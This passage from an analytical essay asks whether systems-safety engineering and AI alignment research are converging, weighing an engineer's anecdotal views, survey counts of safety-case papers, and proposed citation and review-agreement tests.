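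The engineer thinks that many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume that their methods will transfer easily, and that many don't accept that AI poses a serious risk. In the engineer's view, many AI safety researchers rightly doubt that the methods transfer unchanged, but some then dismiss everything engineers know about assurance and governance. The engineer also thinks that specification gaming is another name for a failure that engineers see in autonomous machines.

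This is one person's experience, so it can't show how common such attitudes are. Someone trying to persuade two communities to work together is also likely to remember the rejections. Still, the account suggests that some people in AI know about engineering methods but find them unconvincing, which citation counts can't show.

The preprint by Cârlan and colleagues is a counterexample to the engineer's claim that AI safety researchers make no meaningful use of systems safety methods, although it doesn't show that any company works this way. There is also published evidence, at least on safety cases, against the engineer's claim that the communities are moving further apart. The CSIRO team's list has no frontier AI papers before 2024 and 14 in the next two years.

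### What would count as convergence

Joint workshops and borrowed terms are weak evidence that two fields are coming together. Stronger evidence would include people who repeatedly publish in both fields, citations in both directions, and definitions that both apply in the same way.

| Sign | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated authorship | A single joint paper or a place on a steering committee | People from several institutions publish in both fields over a number of years |
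| Citation in both directions | An alignment paper cites an engineering textbook to define "safety case" | Alignment researchers use methods from SafeComp papers, and SafeComp authors use results from alignment papers |
| Shared definitions | Both fields use the same words and diagrams | Reviewers from both fields accept the same evidence for the same claim |

Some authors move between the two fields, but much of this movement involves York. For example, Feakins and Habli wrote in the same year about frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and about language models in cars for a SafeComp workshop. Similar pairs of papers from several unconnected groups would be much better evidence of a trend.

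An analyst could use the 14 studies on frontier AI and alignment to count citations between the two fields, first by checking the studies' reference lists for safety-engineering work, then by looking for the 14 in the references of later SafeComp and ISSC papers. Doing both by hand would avoid the trouble that databases have with preprints and blog posts. The second count would mean more for conferences from 2026 onward, because few engineering papers from 2024 or 2025 could have cited work that was only months old.

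Finding out whether the two fields define terms the same way requires an experiment. Safety engineers and alignment researchers could independently review the same safety case for an AI model and mark every claim as supported or unsupported. If engineers agreed with alignment researchers about as often as with each other, the two groups would be applying the same standard. If the two groups agreed much less often, the claims they disagreed about would show where their definitions differ.
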